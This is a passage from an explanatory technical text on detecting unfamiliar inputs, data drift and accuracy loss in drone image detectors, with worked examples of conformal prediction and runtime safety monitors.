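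The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), also covers AUROC and gives conditions under which detection is learnable. For a standard type of network, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but it is little practical help because even a 10-by-10 greyscale patch with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions. A more useful condition is that unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

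*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is enough for a weaker form of learning. If every unfamiliar input is more than τ away from every familiar one, a monitor that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example never accepts an unfamiliar input. Its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar inputs. This monitor uses the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1.

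The guarantee is weaker because the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution, so a developer cannot know in advance how many to collect. If the familiar inputs fit within a region of known size, a fixed number of examples is enough, but that number can be enormous. A region ten times as wide as τ contains 100 cells of width τ with two features, and 10²⁰ with twenty. It is also impossible to check the minimum distance for birds that nobody has filmed.

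### Detecting drift in a stream of images

A long run of slightly strange frames may mean that the season or the camera has changed, though a single strange frame may mean little. A two-sample test can detect this drift by comparing a recent window of images with a reference set and estimating how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether recent images differ from a reference set in one measurement at a time, such as brightness. For each possible value, it computes the share of images below that value in each set, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With a large reference set and n recent images, a gap above about 1.36/√n would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. This limit is 0.34 for 16 images and 0.17 for 64. If the largest gap is at a brightness level that 40 per cent of reference images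 and 65 per cent of recent ones fall below, the gap is 0.25, which the test would detect with 64 recent images but not with 16.

A colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, too many to compare directly, so most tests use a smaller set of features. Cima and colleagues point out that a change in the features implies a change in the images, but images can also change in ways that the features leave out. If each of 512 features is tested separately with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about 26 would raise a false alarm in every window, so the limits have to be stricter. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids separate tests by comparing the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the two samples. Xu uses it to compare daytime and night-time driving images.

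Almansour and Tonguz tested eight drift detectors from two free software libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML. They passed features from their aerial image classifiers to each detector in windows of 16, 32 or 64 pictures, and counted how many windows from the new collections it flagged as shifted. Detection generally improved as the windows grew. In the main experiment, the Cramér–von Mises test had consistently high detection rates even with 16 pictures, while a detector based on Hellinger distance had low rates until the windows were larger. The results varied between classifiers and collections, so a company would have to test a drift detector on the kinds of change the company expects.

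They also tested scores for single pictures, which took only 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per picture but were much less reliable. In the main experiment, their AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.77 and their FPR95 from 83 to 88 per cent.

The measured delays do not include the time needed to fill a window. At 30 frames a second, 64 frames take 2.1 seconds, and a bird flying at 15 metres per second covers 32 metres in that time. Those frames would also be nearly identical, so a useful window might have to sample one frame a second, which would take about a minute to fill. Drift detection is therefore better suited to noticing the start of the migration season than to avoiding a particular bird. In the study, every picture in a shifted window came from the new collection, whereas migration begins with a few birds among many ordinary frames.

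A drift alarm can also trigger retraining. In *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*, Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues (2020) used fixed cameras at watering places in Texas. Their system averaged each day's pictures to remove animals and moving shadows, then compared the result with averages from the training days. A classifier trained on pictures from July 2017 found only 67 per cent of the animals on one day in July 2019 and gave false alarms on 40 per cent of the empty pictures. The system flagged that day as changed, and after retraining with some of that day's pictures, the classifier made no errors on the test pictures from the same day. This is weak evidence of lasting improvement, because pictures taken on the same day at one site are similar. The method would also need changes for a drone, since averaging pictures from a moving camera produces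 a blur.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A drift test can show that the images have changed, but not whether accuracy has fallen. Some methods try to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. If a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.9 and another 100 a confidence of 0.6, the estimated accuracy is 75 per cent. The estimate is right on average if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that 90 per cent of boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level.

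Developers can improve a detector's calibration by using validation data to rescale its confidence scores, but the correction may fail when the distribution changes. Suppose a detector labels 200 objects with an average confidence of 0.75, and 150 of the labels are correct. Average confidence then gives an accurate estimate of accuracy, 75 per cent. If 100 birds now appear and the detector labels each of them "drone" with a confidence of 0.86, the estimate rises to 79 per cent, while the true accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

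Another method uses a confidence threshold to estimate the detector's error rate in a new place. The developer sets the threshold so that the share of familiar boxes below it matches the error rate on those boxes. If the detector errs on 4 per cent of familiar boxes and 4 per cent have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7, and the share of boxes below 0.7 in the new place is the estimated error rate there. This works for changes that make the detector less confident, such as mild blur, but again fails for birds that it labels as drones with high confidence.

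Comparing two detectors' answers gives a minimum for their combined error rate. If they disagree on 20 per cent of objects, at least one is wrong on each of those objects, so their error rates must add up to at least 20 per cent. Agreement does not set a maximum, because both detectors may make the same mistake.

None of these methods can detect a change in the labelling rule, which leaves the images and the model's outputs exactly as they were.

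### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of one answer, and guarantees that the set contains the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The developer takes n labelled calibration examples that were not used for training and, for each one, subtracts the model's confidence in the correct class from 1. The developer then sorts the results from smallest to largest and, for a 90 per cent guarantee, takes the value q at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. For a new object, the set contains every class with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

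With 99 calibration examples, q is the 90th value. If q is 0.8, the set contains every class with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model assigns an object a confidence of 0.65 for "drone", 0.25 for "aircraft" and less than 0.2 for every other class, the set is {drone, aircraft}.

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new example's value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90 per cent. This holds even if the network is poor, although a poor network will produce large sets.

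An unknown object breaks the guarantee because its correct class is not on the model's list. The bird that the model classified as a drone with 0.86 confidence gets the set {drone}, which looks like a certain answer. If 10 per cent of objects are unknown and the method still covers 90 per cent of the rest, overall coverage falls to 81 per cent.

Coverage can also fall when every class is known, because the 90 per cent is an average. If dusk makes up 10 per cent of the calibration data, the sets could contain the correct class for every daylight object but for no dusk object. Coverage would then drop to 60 per cent if dusk rose to 40 per cent of flying. Weighting the calibration examples can correct for such a change, but only if they include enough dusk images.

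The same reasoning can limit a monitor's false alarms. If the monitor flags an input only when it looks less familiar than all n calibration inputs, the chance of flagging a new familiar input is at most 1/(n + 1). At 30 frames a second, limiting false alarms to an average of one an hour takes 107,999 calibration frames. These must be exchangeable with the frames in use, and neighbouring frames from a few flights would not be. The limit applies only to familiar inputs, so it does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a bird.

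### What happens after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the drone can do something safer in response. It could slow down, hover, land, switch to another sensor or signal its operator for help. Each response has a drawback. If an hour of flight produced 5,400 separate alarms and the drone hovered for ten seconds after each, it would need 15 hours of hovering.

ASTM F3269-17, a technical standard for unmanned aircraft, describes an arrangement in which a simple, trusted monitor checks a complex function and switches to a recovery function if something goes wrong. Cima and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centreline while taxiing. Its monitor stops the aircraft if GPS and inertial sensors show that it is too far from the centreline, or if the network's output differs greatly from that of conventional vision software. The monitor also includes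 a network that checks for unfamiliar images, but the designers did not trust this check enough to rely on it for safety.

Cima and colleagues doubt that this arrangement can replace assurance of the network itself. Stopping is simple, but a stationary aircraft on a runway may be in danger. Hovering would leave the delivery drone in the path of an approaching bird, and an emergency landing could put it on a road.

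They also argue that recognising danger can be as hard as the original task. To reliably recognise when a traffic detector has missed an aircraft, a monitor would have to detect the aircraft itself. In that case, developers might get a more reliable system by putting the extra complexity into the main detector. Even a perfect monitor would reveal failures without making them less frequent. Switching between two controllers can also introduce new faults.

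Cima and colleagues call checks for unfamiliar inputs essential, because a test result no longer applies when the inputs fall outside the distribution it covered. But they object to treating the network as an untested black box and relying on the monitor for safety. They want the network, tracker and monitor together to meet a high standard of assurance.

In one set of hazard ratings for an autonomous aircraft, losing traffic detection while no other aircraft poses a threat is minor if the system reports the loss and hazardous if it does not. When another aircraft does pose a threat, the loss is hazardous if reported and catastrophic if not. A warning therefore reduces the danger in both cases, but a serious hazard remains if the aircraft has no other way to detect the threat.

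The argument that a monitor is as hard to build as the detector is strongest when both use the same image. A separate sensor can sometimes make the monitor's task simpler. GPS can show that an aircraft has left the centreline without detecting the painted line, and radar can detect an approaching object without identifying it. Sun glare doesn't hide a bird from radar, but radar can miss small birds and may be too heavy or use too much power for a small drone. If the drone dodges whenever the camera or radar reports an object, it will also respond to false alarms from both.
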